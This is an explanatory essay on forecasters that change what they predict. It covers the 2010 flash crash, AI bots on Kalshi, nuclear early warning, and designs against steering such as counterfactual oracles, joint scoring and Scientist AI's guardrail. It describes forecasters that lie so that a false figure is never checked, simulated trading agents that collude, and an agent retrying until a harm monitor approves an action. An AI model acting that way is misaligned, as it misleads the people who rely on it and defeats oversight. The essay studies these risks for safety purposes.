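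Making the forecast true doesn't make it profitable. If buyers below £100 are waiting in the same steps, from £99.90 down to £98, and nobody else has reacted, she gets only £98.95 on average when she sells, and loses £40,000. To profit from the rise she caused, she needs other people to follow her and buy at the higher price. Large investors normally treat price impact as a cost. Himivest (2010), an investment newsletter, cites a study in which trades by ABP, a Dutch pension fund with €156 billion, moved prices against it by an average of 0.20 per cent when it bought and 0.26 per cent when it sold. At the average for purchases, buying €10 million of shares would cost it an extra €20,000.

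A trader can also move a price by publishing an opinion, which costs much less than buying shares. Edwin Dorsey, a former hedge-fund employee, wrote a newsletter called The Bear Cave whose investigations affected the share prices of several companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Kalshi trader ‘Kenobi’ makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet* (2026). Dorsey's authority came from his readers, whereas the buyer of 20,000 shares had to pay for it.

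### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the two main American market regulators. Worries about European government debt had already pushed prices down that day. A mutual-fund company then decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against further losses. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

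The company used software that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When it had made a sale of similar size before, with some manual trading and with software that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the sale took 20 minutes. The report's executive summary gives the sequence, in New York time:

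| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 | The company's software starts selling |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | The E-mini falls by about 3 per cent. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds or less, sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had accumulated |
| 2.45.13 to 2.45.27 | These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 per cent |
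| 2.45.28 | The exchange's software stops trading for five seconds |
| 2.45.33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and then begins to recover |
| 2.51 | The company's software finishes selling, while prices are rising |
| About 3.00 | Most share prices have returned to normal levels |

In the first 13 minutes the software sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. In that time, investors selling for longer-term reasons sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those buying for longer-term reasons bought only about 50,000, which left about 30,000 for others to buy. The intermediaries that usually fill such gaps could not hold nearly that many. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade over four days and found that these firms together never held more than 6,000. Other firms bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the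 fall to the stock market.

The 9 per cent rule made matters worse because it increased sales whenever trading volume rose, even if there were no more buyers. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in a minute, the software would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast firms then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 40,000, the software would aim to sell 3,600, although no new buyer had arrived. Outstanding orders to buy had meanwhile shrunk from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to about 1,000, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, an SEC adviser's talk to an industry conference (Berman, 2010).

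None of these programs met the combined condition for controlling the market. The selling software had speed and authority, since it acted within a minute and didn't need approval for each sale. But it didn't compare the effects of selling faster or slower. It only followed a rule that its owner had set badly. The high-frequency traders came closer to forecasting. On the three days before the crash, prices tended to rise in the second after these firms bought and to stay higher for the next 20 seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between the firms' trades and price changes stayed the same during the crash, which gives no sign that the firms had switched to a plan for driving prices down. Berman thinks they traded along with the wave of selling but didn't directly cause it.

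How much the $4.1 billion sale was to blame is less certain than the timeline suggests. More than half of the 75,000 contracts were sold after 2.45 p.m., when the price was recovering, and the individual sales did not coincide with all of the price moves. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit.

The five-second pause worked because it stopped trading for everyone at once. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, so buyers had time to appear, and the exchange restarted with an auction. In the stock market, each firm had its own pause, and these made the fall worse. When prices fell too far, a firm's software stopped trading while its staff tried to work out whether the prices were real or a data error. Many firms decided it was safer to stay out, which removed buyers while other people's automatic sell orders kept arriving. Procter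 & Gamble shares were down 23 per cent at one point and 36 per cent a minute later. Berman estimated that about $25 million of buying would have been enough to stop the fall at the first price.

Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier levels, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them. The SEC then approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share for everyone if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. Human review can therefore make a fast process worse if the reviewers withdraw while the process continues.

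The crash is well-documented evidence that automated trading can move prices faster than people can respond, but it was not a catastrophe. The main indices closed only about 3 per cent down that day.

### AI forecasters that trade on Kalshi

In 2026 AI systems that forecast a wide range of events began to make money from their forecasts. Many traded on Kalshi, an American exchange where a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies about a 20 per cent chance. The Straits Times reported that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. According to Hindustan Times, this was the sixth-best return in the exchange's history.

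His money doubled almost 16 times, about once every two weeks. Another seven months at that rate would have given him more than $100 billion, on an exchange whose entire trading volume in the third quarter of 2026 was about $142 billion (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*). When Astral Codex Ten asked the developer whether he could do it again, he said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest.

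Price impact explains much of this. If an AI correctly puts an event at 30 per cent and the contract costs 20 cents, each contract earns 10 cents on average. But buying pushes the price up, and at 30 cents the expected profit is gone. A trader with $35 won't notice the effect, while one with $1 million may use up the whole opportunity with a small part of his money.

If his AI did take the easy money, its bets probably moved some prices toward its forecasts. This is an inference from what he said, because neither he nor the press has published the trades. Toby Shevlane of Mantic told The Straits Times that AI forecasts were "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, since some customers used them in trading decisions. He sells the forecasts, and he gave no measurement of their impact. The profits are also weak evidence of unusual power over prices. Dorsey, a human, also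 made nearly $2 million on Kalshi in 2026, almost half of it from one bet about Nvidia's chief executive. FutureSearch's AI had earned a more ordinary 6 per cent on $100,000 between June and September.

A trader can control the event as well as its price only if somebody acts on the price or the trader acts on the event directly. The delay between a price change and action on it is getting shorter. In September 2026 the investing app Public announced that its users' AI agents could trade event contracts through Kalshi, or use prediction-market prices as a signal for managing the rest of their investments (Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). A bet on a recession could then lead other people's agents to sell shares before any of those people had read about it.

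The second link is motive. Someone who buys 100,000 contracts at 10 cents each spends $10,000 and receives $100,000 if the event happens, so they would profit from causing it if doing so cost less than $90,000. Astral Codex Ten mentions bettors who have already acted on such a motive, threatening journalists to suppress information that would have cost them money, though it calls such cases rare. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes a different problem, in which insiders' bets disclose military plans. In November the US Senate passed a bill to ban bets on death, assassination and war (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi, Utah, And The Consequences Of Playing Chicken With States*).

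None of these accounts describes a bot that changed an event to win its bet. The nearest evidence is a 2025 simulation study by researchers at Wharton and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, described in MEXC's opinion article *Bot AI bertaruh pada masa depan, tapi mereka curang*. In the simulation, AI trading agents colluded to raise their joint profits although nobody had programmed them to. This suggests that trading programs can learn to steer prices when doing so is profitable, but it doesn't show that any have done so on Kalshi.

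### Nuclear warning

A land-based nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. In that time satellites have to detect the launch, officers have to judge whether it is real, aides have to reach and brief the president, and any order has to reach the crews who would carry it out. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that this would leave him six minutes to decide.

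The decision is so rushed because of *launch on warning*, the option of firing missiles on the evidence of sensors, before the enemy's warheads arrive. The United States and Russia both keep this option. Its purpose is to launch missiles in silos, whose positions the enemy knows, before they can be destroyed. Missiles on submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, so a country that relied on them could wait to see whether any warheads exploded before it responded.

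Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The alarm was indeed false, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

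Petrov could not have launched anything. Had he passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors would still have had to believe it, and the radars would still have detected nothing, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war. But his reasons for doubting the warning came from outside the satellite system, which shows what a human can add to a machine's assessment. He later said he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and his colleagues had learned to give and obey orders. Another officer that night might have given the warning much more authority.

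His doubts also had a sound statistical basis. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and the chance of an attack on any given day is one in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, it gives about 100 false alarms and one true one, so the chance that an alarm is true is roughly 1 per cent. If independent radars wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100, a confirmed alarm is as likely to be true as false. Radar confirmation therefore raises the odds of an attack a hundredfold, and a lack of confirmation nearly rules one out, but waiting for the radars takes several of the few minutes available under launch on warning.

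AI could help by combining the sensors' data sooner, which would leave more of those minutes for the decision. It could also give the president a confident probability that nobody has time to examine. Developers would find it very hard to establish how far to trust that probability, because no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles. Every such alarm so far has been false, so a program that always answered "false alarm" would have a perfect record. Developers would have to rely on simulations and missile tests to teach a program what an attack looks like.

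Governments have promised to keep people in charge:

- In 2022 the United States undertook to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments the same year.
- In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not part of that agreement.
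- The following month Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision.

These commitments rule out a fully automatic launch, the clearest example of a trigger. They protect a human's formal authority to decide but don't guarantee effective authority. They would still be met if a president had six minutes to decide, saw only the machine's assessment, and would launch whenever it reported an attack.

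Nobody can measure a nuclear warning's authority by experiment, and the historical record provides little evidence about it. All known false alarms have ended without a launch. But if five of them had reached people with the power to launch, five refusals would be statistically compatible with a chance of launch as high as 45 per cent each time. A person who decides in minutes limits a warning's authority if they have evidence that the machine didn't supply, as Petrov did, and can accept the consequences of being wrong. Automation bias matters more when neither condition holds.

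An early-warning system lacks the compute element because it doesn't choose its reports for their effects. It would therefore not be in control even if a false report started a war, though the war would be just as harmful. Early-warning systems have produced documented false alarms. A nuclear war caused by one is conjecture, as is the idea that AI would make such a war more likely, but neither conjecture depends on new technology or an AI with aims of its own.

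### A forecaster with no machinery

A forecaster might gain control without access to brakes, missiles or money if enough people acted on its forecasts. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) that investors trust so much that share prices move whichever way it predicts. A prediction of either a rise or a fall would come true, as with Heitzig's start-up.

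Such a forecaster would have even more influence if governments consulted it too. Suppose a country has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting on its debt this year if nobody sees a forecast. When the forecaster publishes a probability p of default, investors demand higher interest, which adds 0.5p to the risk. Foreign governments that might have lent to the country hold back, which adds another 0.4p.

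| Who acts on the forecast | True probability of default | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.05 | 5% |
| Investors | 0.05 + 0.5p | 10% |
| Investors and governments | 0.05 + 0.9p | 50% |

Neither audience overreacts by itself, but their reactions add up, so an honest forecast ends up at ten times the original risk. The finance minister may not realise why. If she checks the forecast against the bond market, she finds that investors agree with it, because they have read it too.

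A forecaster that chose its answer for the best expected score would do worse, announcing either 0 or 100 per cent instead of the honest 50. Under squared error, the honest answer has an expected loss of 0.25. Announcing 0 lowers the risk of default to 5 per cent, and announcing 100 raises it to 95 per cent, but the expected loss is 0.05 in both cases. Because the two false answers score equally well, whatever breaks the tie would largely decide whether the country defaulted.

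On this argument, trust alone could give a forecaster control. Comparing a few hundred announcements would take little compute. Investors would act within minutes, long before a parliament or a lending committee could meet. The officials who might have undone the damage would be asking the same forecaster what to do. The argument still holds only if the forecaster picks answers for their effects, which honest training might prevent.

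### Rivals, disagreement and ignored advice

One reply is that there will be several forecasters. If readers gave equal weight to five, and the other four kept their answers fixed, a single forecaster could move the risk of default by only 18 points, a fifth of 90. But honest rivals would not keep their answers fixed. Each would allow for the first forecaster's effect on readers, and for the effect of the other revised forecasts. If the first announces p and the other four announce the true probability q, then

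q = 0.05 + 0.9 × (p + 4q) ÷ 5

The solution is q = 0.18 when the first forecaster announces 0 and q = 0.82 when it announces 1. It can still move the risk by 64 points despite four honest rivals, because their truthful forecasts pass on its influence. Rubi and Johannes reach a similar conclusion in words. They imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have an oracle that ignores its own influence on semiconductor prices but allows for the other's. Each oracle keeps adjusting its answer to the other's until both settle on a self-fulfilling one.

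Competition protects people better when they react less to forecasts. If only the investors respond, the same calculation gives a range of 17 points, from 8 to 25 per cent. A dishonest forecaster might also lose readers once its record suffered. But the country in the example defaults 95 per cent of the time after a forecast of certain default, so few readers would consider the record bad.

Rival forecasters may also disagree, which would give readers a reason not to trust any one of them. Astral Codex Ten expects AI forecasters to converge in time but thinks that company bias, government pressure or differences in training data could prevent this. It suggests using prediction markets to settle disputes by trusting the AI that wins money from the others. This works where outcomes don't depend much on the price, because traders who know better can profit by betting against a price that is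 too high. But if a false price causes the outcome it predicts, as it could for Heitzig's start-up, traders who bet against it lose money.

Agreement between forecasters is hard to interpret. FutureSearch and Preseen gave similar answers about respiratory infections, which could mean that both were right or that both relied on similar language models and the same websites. Forecasters that share a source of error give little more protection than the Nevada earthquake sensors that shared one faulty link.

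The last reply is that people ignore good advice all the time. Astral Codex Ten points out that governments keep policies which hardly any expert supports, and that people repeat false claims online when an AI on their phone could correct them. Its author also set aside a forecast. He asked the two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The movement he belongs to has put much of its money and energy into this idea. The systems put the probability at 1 and 2.2 per cent. He decided that such questions were probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, and did not give up on the treaty.

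He may have been right, and the judges in Dane County also gave their risk score little weight. But the habit of discounting forecasts protects elections and legislation better than markets, because a trader who ignores an accurate forecast loses money to people who use it, while a voter loses nothing. Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told The Straits Times that hedge funds were the quickest to buy AI forecasts. Like the depositors in Merton's imaginary bank, a trader doesn't have to believe a forecast to act on it, as long as she expects others to do so.

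Astral Codex Ten suggests that many years of very good predictions might build a habit of relying on AI forecasters, much as some bad calls by experts damaged trust in expertise. Control by a universally trusted forecaster is still conjecture. Newsletters have moved share prices and AI systems have made money on forecasts, but no forecaster has anything close to the trust the argument requires, and nobody has shown that a forecaster in public use picks its answers for their effects. The argument is strongest for bank runs and debt crises, where people act within hours and fear that others will act first.

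## Ways to keep a forecaster from steering

The newspaper's forecaster earned its best score by announcing that the bank could not fail, because the newspaper graded it on an outcome that readers' reactions changed. One remedy is to grade the forecaster only on forecasts that nobody reads.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a *counterfactual oracle*. After the forecaster answers a question, a random draw decides whether people see the answer. In, say, one case in 100, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event, and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. In the other 99 cases, people read the answer and the forecaster gets a reward of zero, whether it was right or wrong. Because the forecaster answers without knowing the result of the draw, it does best by giving the answer that would be correct if nobody read it, which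 is 20 per cent for the newspaper's bank.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the design with a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. For an ordinary forecaster, one arrow runs from its answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to its reward, and steering requires both. When people read the answer, the reward is fixed at zero, which removes the arrow into the reward, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing the world. When nobody reads it, the forecaster still has a reason to change the world, but it can't, because the arrow from the answer to the world is gone.

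Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on the 26 invented companies whose profits respond to published forecasts. Without a forecast, the companies' profits range from 0 to 25. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict these profits, using only the cases in which nobody read its forecast. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the cases where people read the forecast, as the profit equation implies. A company that would earn 25 without a forecast earns 32.5 once people have read a forecast of 25, so a perfectly trained network is wrong by 7.5.

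Heitzig objects that a forecast that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world, since anyone reading it knows the assumption is false. If the newspaper prints 20 per cent, its readers' reactions raise the bank's chance of failure to 28 per cent. The objection matters little when readers barely affect the outcome, and such a forecast can be useful even when readers do change the outcome. A hospital deciding which patients to call after discharge may want to know who would return if nobody acted on the forecast. But a depositor who wants to know whether her money is safe needs the chance of failure after everyone else has read the newspaper.

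The design also limits what people can ask. A machine must be able to check the answer, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer stays hidden. People also mustn't put the same question to a second forecaster in those cases, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer and might be steered by it. Training is also slow, because if one answer in 100 is hidden, it takes 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers.

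Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal lets people read every answer but restricts the forecaster to a short list of answers they consider safe. This limits how much information an answer can convey, but one word may be enough to start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against using this method for questions where naming an unlikely outcome would make it likely.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

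A forecaster has no reason to make the world more predictable if its rivals gain just as much from the change. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses this fact to design a scoring system for two or more forecasters:

joint score = own score under a proper scoring rule − average score of the other forecasters under the same rule

The joint scores always add up to zero, so one forecaster can gain only if another loses. With squared error, a forecaster's expected loss was q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where q is the true probability and p the forecast. The term q(1 − q), which made steering worthwhile, is the same for every forecaster and cancels out of the joint scores.

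Suppose the newspaper prints two forecasts and its readers react to the average. If one forecaster announces 0 and the other 1/3, the bank's true chance of failure is 0.267. The first forecaster's expected loss is then 0.267 and the second's is 0.200, so the first does worse by 0.067. If both announce 1/3, they tie, and neither can gain by changing its answer alone.

This simple version would fail if reactions to the forecasts were stronger. If each one-point rise in the average forecast raised the chance of failure by 1.2 points, a forecaster could win by exaggerating, because the outcome would end up closer to its false figure than to its rival's honest one. Hudson instead asks for a separate forecast for each action a decision-maker might take. If the forecasts affect the outcome only through her choice, they have no further effect once she has chosen.

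In Hudson's example, an intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient dies 90 per cent of the time without this care and 20 per cent with it. A single forecaster that gives one figure scores best by announcing exactly 70 per cent, so these patients don't get the care and 90 per cent of them die.

Asking a single forecaster for two figures, one with the care and one without, doesn't solve the problem. If it honestly reports 20 and 90 per cent, the unit gives the care, and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.16. If it reports 95 instead of 20, the unit withholds the care, and the expected loss falls to 0.09. Nobody discovers that the 95 was false, because none of these patients receives the care.

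With two forecasters, the unit can use the more favourable forecast for each action. Both report 90 per cent without the care in this table:

| Forecaster A: chance of death with care | Forecaster B: chance of death with care | Unit's choice | A's joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Care | 0 |
| 95% | 95% | No care | 0 |
| 95% | 20% | Care | −0.56 |

If both lie, either can gain 0.56 by switching to the truth, which makes the unit give the care and exposes the other's false figure. Exaggerating the benefits of the worse action doesn't help a forecaster, because the unit would choose that action and discover the exaggeration. Hudson proves that, whenever no forecaster can gain by changing its answers while the others keep theirs, the decision-maker chooses the action she would prefer if she knew the true probabilities. She doesn't have to tell the forecasters which outcomes she prefers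 or put a value on each.

Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind gives the guarantee. Ordinary competition, which rewards each forecaster for its own accuracy, is therefore unlikely to produce honest forecasts. The five rivals in the debt-crisis example had no such rule, and the honest ones transmitted the dishonest one's influence.

Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. To reward steering, the training adjusted the forecasts for their effect on the decision-maker's choice. Models trained with ordinary scoring became the most accurate about the action she chose, because they steered her towards actions with predictable results. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and her results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both this accuracy and her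 results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson retrained models that had already learned to steer. Joint scoring of two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced steering faster and further than training in which forecasts had no effect on her choice.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information. If one has better information than its rival about the effects of extra care, its expected score is higher than its rival's whenever the unit gives that care, so it may exaggerate the benefits to get that action chosen. Hudson's experiment found no such dishonesty, but the forecasters' predictions differed only slightly. Copies of one model fit the assumption better, but they also share its mistakes, and the scoring doesn't penalize a mistake that they all make.

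The list of actions must also be detailed, because a forecaster asked only which restaurant a diner will enjoy can still influence what she orders there. Adding detail makes the list much longer, but Hudson shows that the decision-maker can find the best action by repeatedly comparing two halves of the list, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million actions. No list can cover the reactions of a million newspaper readers, so joint scoring suits advice to one decision-maker better than public forecasts.

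### Training that ignores the effects of answers

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require consequence-invariant training for Scientist AI, a proposed system built around a model that estimates probabilities. Their paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gives requirements and a mathematical argument for the system's safety, but not a finished design.

The model learns from a fixed set of records, most of which treat text as something a person said. For example, a record would state that a newspaper called a bank sound, and the model would have to estimate separately whether the bank was sound. Bengio and colleagues want to keep the model from imitating the people who wrote the text, including their aims. The model's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that follows from its starting assumptions and the records.

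The training rule forbids developers from rewarding a model for what happens after people use its answers, and from comparing several saved versions in use and keeping the most accurate. Developers may add later events to the records used to train a new model, but only as facts for it to explain.

Separate software, not the model, chooses what the newspaper prints. The model predicts what would happen after each possible announcement, and the software looks for one that would be correct once published. For the bank in the newspaper example, the model would predict a 28 per cent chance of failure if the newspaper printed 20 per cent and a 40 per cent chance if it printed 50, and the software would choose 33. If several announcements would be correct, the software must choose between them by a written rule that people can audit, such as picking the one with the least predicted harm.

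Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the training rule, based on swapping futures that were equally likely at the start. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right at random, and forecasting a move to the right makes that move more likely. Consequence-invariant training can't favour a model that steers the marker to +10 over its mirror image, which steers it to −10.

This symmetry gives no protection against a goal that looks the same from both sides, such as keeping the marker at 0. Making events predictable may be another such goal, because it favors no particular outcome. The plain rule against rewarding the effects of published answers does exclude training a forecaster to make events predictable. Bengio and colleagues say that the exact relationship between the plain rule and the formal one still needs study.

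### The guardrail and the bound

Before the software releases an answer, a *guardrail* checks whether releasing it would make a specified harm more likely. It asks the model for the probability of the harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld, and calculates

increase in risk = logit(probability if released) − logit(probability if withheld)

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). If the increase reaches a set threshold, the software withholds the answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. An answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 to 2 per cent would have an increase of 0.70, so the software would withhold it. One that raised the chance from 40 to 41 per cent would have an increase of only 0.04 and would pass, although both answers add one percentage point.

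Small increases can build up. If 100 answers each added 0.04 and the increases simply summed, the chance of harm would rise from 1 to about 36 per cent without any answer reaching the threshold. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a model dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the total risk above a second limit. They prove that

probability of getting a dangerous model ≤ C × R

To define R, they group the possible models, before any training, by their performance on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share of dangerous models. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous model would be at most one in a million.

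The safety case requires C and R to be small, but the inequality can't establish that they are. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires a model to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions, which few models would do by chance. They argue that C is small because training never rewards the effects of a model's answers, so it gives no direct signal favouring dangerous models.

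Neither number is easy to measure. Almost no untrained network predicts well, so developers can't sample untrained networks to find out what share of the good predictors are dangerous. The argument for a small R also fits harms that take hundreds of misleading answers, as some plots would, better than harms that take only one. A single false announcement could start a bank run, so the guardrail would have to make only one large mistake.

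Bengio and colleagues exclude several dangers from their guarantee:

- people who deliberately misuse an honest model
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- agents that other developers build on top of the model
- hazards that the training records don't reveal.

The guarantee also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice. This is reasonable for a forecast that could start a bank run, but an earthquake warning would need a different rule, because withholding it would leave trains running when they should stop.

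### Answering with a range

When several announcements would be correct, the Scientist AI software still has to choose one. Heitzig's design removes that choice by reporting a range of probabilities that a rule fully determines.

A forecaster can still steer if the only rule is that the true probability after publication must fall within the reported range. A range of 0 to 100 per cent always passes. In the start-up example, so do 10 per cent and 90 per cent, and the forecaster could choose between them. Heitzig's stricter test allows for readers who act on only part of the answer. In its simplest form, the forecaster reports the smallest range that will contain the true probability whichever part of it readers act on, even if they ignore it all.

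The newspaper's range for the bank must include 20 per cent, the chance of failure if readers ignore the forecast. But readers might act on 20 per cent, which would raise the chance to 28, so the range must include 28 too. Acting on 28 would raise the chance again, and so on up to 33.3 per cent, as in repeated retraining. The newspaper therefore prints "20 to 33 per cent". If readers act on the midpoint, the true chance is about 31 per cent, which is inside the range.

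Heitzig proves that the smallest range always runs from the probability without a forecast to the figure that repeated correction would reach from there, if two conditions hold. The true probability must rise smoothly with the announced figure, or at least never fall. Announcing a range must also not lead to a probability outside those that announcing its individual figures would produce.

The range can depend heavily on its starting point. Suppose these conditions hold for the start-up, whose self-consistent forecasts are 10, 80 and 90 per cent:

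| Chance of success without a forecast | Reported range |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10 to 40% |
| 79% | 10 to 79% |
| 81% | 81 to 90% |

A two-point error in estimating the starting probability can turn an encouraging forecast into one that frightens investors away. That probability is hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened without a forecast. Heitzig offers another rule that includes every self-consistent forecast, and in his version of the start-up example it gives a range of 10 to 90 per cent. That range doesn't favour success or failure, but it hardly helps a founder decide whether to leave her job, and she has to pick a number herself if she needs one.

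People still make choices, but only when they design the rule or read the answer. The forecaster can't pick a different answer each time to suit an aim of its own. A guardrail could also approve an action only if the highest estimate of harm in a range is acceptable, and refer uncertain cases to a person.

### What honest forecasts leave unsolved

None of the four designs removes the influence of an honest forecast. Applied to the newspaper's bank, they give these results:

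| Forecaster | Announced chance of failure | True chance after publication |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | None | 20% |
| One that steers for the best score | 0% | 20% |
| Counterfactual oracle | 20% | 28% |
| Two jointly scored forecasters | 33% | 33% |
| Scientist AI without its guardrail | 33% | 33% |
| Set-valued forecaster | 20 to 33% | 28 to 33% if readers act on a figure in the range |

The bank is more likely to fail after any of the honest forecasts than after the lie. That isn't a reason to prefer the lie, since for the weaker bank the best-scoring lie raised the chance of failure to 80 per cent. But preventing steering still leaves the newspaper to decide whether to publish, and only the guardrail addresses that decision directly. If its designers counted the bank's failure as a harm, publishing 33 per cent would add 0.69 to the risk, above the example threshold of 0.5, and the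 software would withhold the forecast.

The designs also can't stop an owner from connecting an honest forecaster to other machinery to make a planner, such as one that trades shares. Honest forecasts make the planner more effective.

A *tool AI* only answers questions and leaves people to act. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for systems trained on questions whose correct answers don't depend on what the system says. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that owners will have strong reasons to let their AIs act by themselves. Branwen argued that an AI that does so will outcompete one that waits for a person, because people are slow and expensive. It can also become more capable by choosing which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing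 time. A company that kept its AI as an adviser would then lose business to rivals that didn't.

The cases above support part of this argument. Metrolink automated its brakes to save the time its drivers needed to apply them, and investors can now let AI agents trade on prediction markets. But automation doesn't always give a system more freedom to choose. Metrolink's managers still set the thresholds, and aid agencies decide in advance what they will fund when a flood is forecast. Competitive pressure to give systems more freedom is strongest where speed brings profit and the operator doesn't bear all the harm from a mistake.

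A trusted forecaster can be useful even if agents do most of the work. Bengio and colleagues suggest using theirs as a check on agents. The agent would propose an action, the forecaster would estimate the chance of harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate was too high. A bank could then use a fast trading agent without relying on the agent's own account of the risks.

This check has to keep up with the agent. A forecaster that takes five minutes can review a loan but not a trade that lasts a second. The check also weakens if the agent can keep trying. If the forecaster wrongly approves 1 per cent of harmful actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent that proposes 100 different harmful actions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. Operators could reduce this risk by limiting the number of proposals and investigating an agent after several rejections.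 They would also have to define the harm, a problem that Bengio and colleagues leave open.

### Withholding forecasts to measure their influence

An institution that uses a forecaster can measure the forecaster's influence by withholding some forecasts at random. A counterfactual oracle already does this for training, and the cases with withheld forecasts could serve as a comparison group for those where people read the forecast. The method doesn't require access to the model or a theory of how readers react.

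Suppose a credit agency forecasts which small firms will close within a year. From 10,000 high-risk firms, it picks 1,000 at random and withholds their forecasts, so lenders judge them from their accounts alone. If 22 per cent of these firms close, against 28 per cent of the 9,000 whose forecasts were published, publication raised the closure rate by about 6 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 9 points. If the agency had withheld forecasts for only 100 firms out of 1,000, the same 6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

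The gap measures influence, all of which could come from an honest forecaster. To look for steering, the agency would need the causal test described earlier. But a small gap would mean that steering could be doing only limited harm in these cases, and the agency could use a large gap to decide where to look.

The comparison fails if lenders learn the missing forecasts from another agency, or if they treat a missing forecast as bad news. It also works poorly for a single public forecast, such as the chance of a national recession, because withholding it affects everyone at once and leaves no comparison group. In those cases researchers may have to rely on simulations or on slower comparisons between periods with and without a forecast.

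Withholding a useful forecast can harm people. If a hospital's warnings save five lives for every 1,000 patients, withholding them from 1,000 patients would be expected to result in five more deaths. But if doctors respond to the forecasts by denying patients a treatment that works, patients whose forecasts are withheld are better off. A hospital that doesn't yet know whether its forecasts help or harm has good reason to run a trial that withholds some of them, especially before it introduces them everywhere. The case for a trial weakens as evidence of benefit builds up, so the hospital should decide in advance how many forecasts to withhold and what result would end the trial. An earthquake warning service shouldn't withhold genuine alerts, because it already has good reason to think that they protect people.
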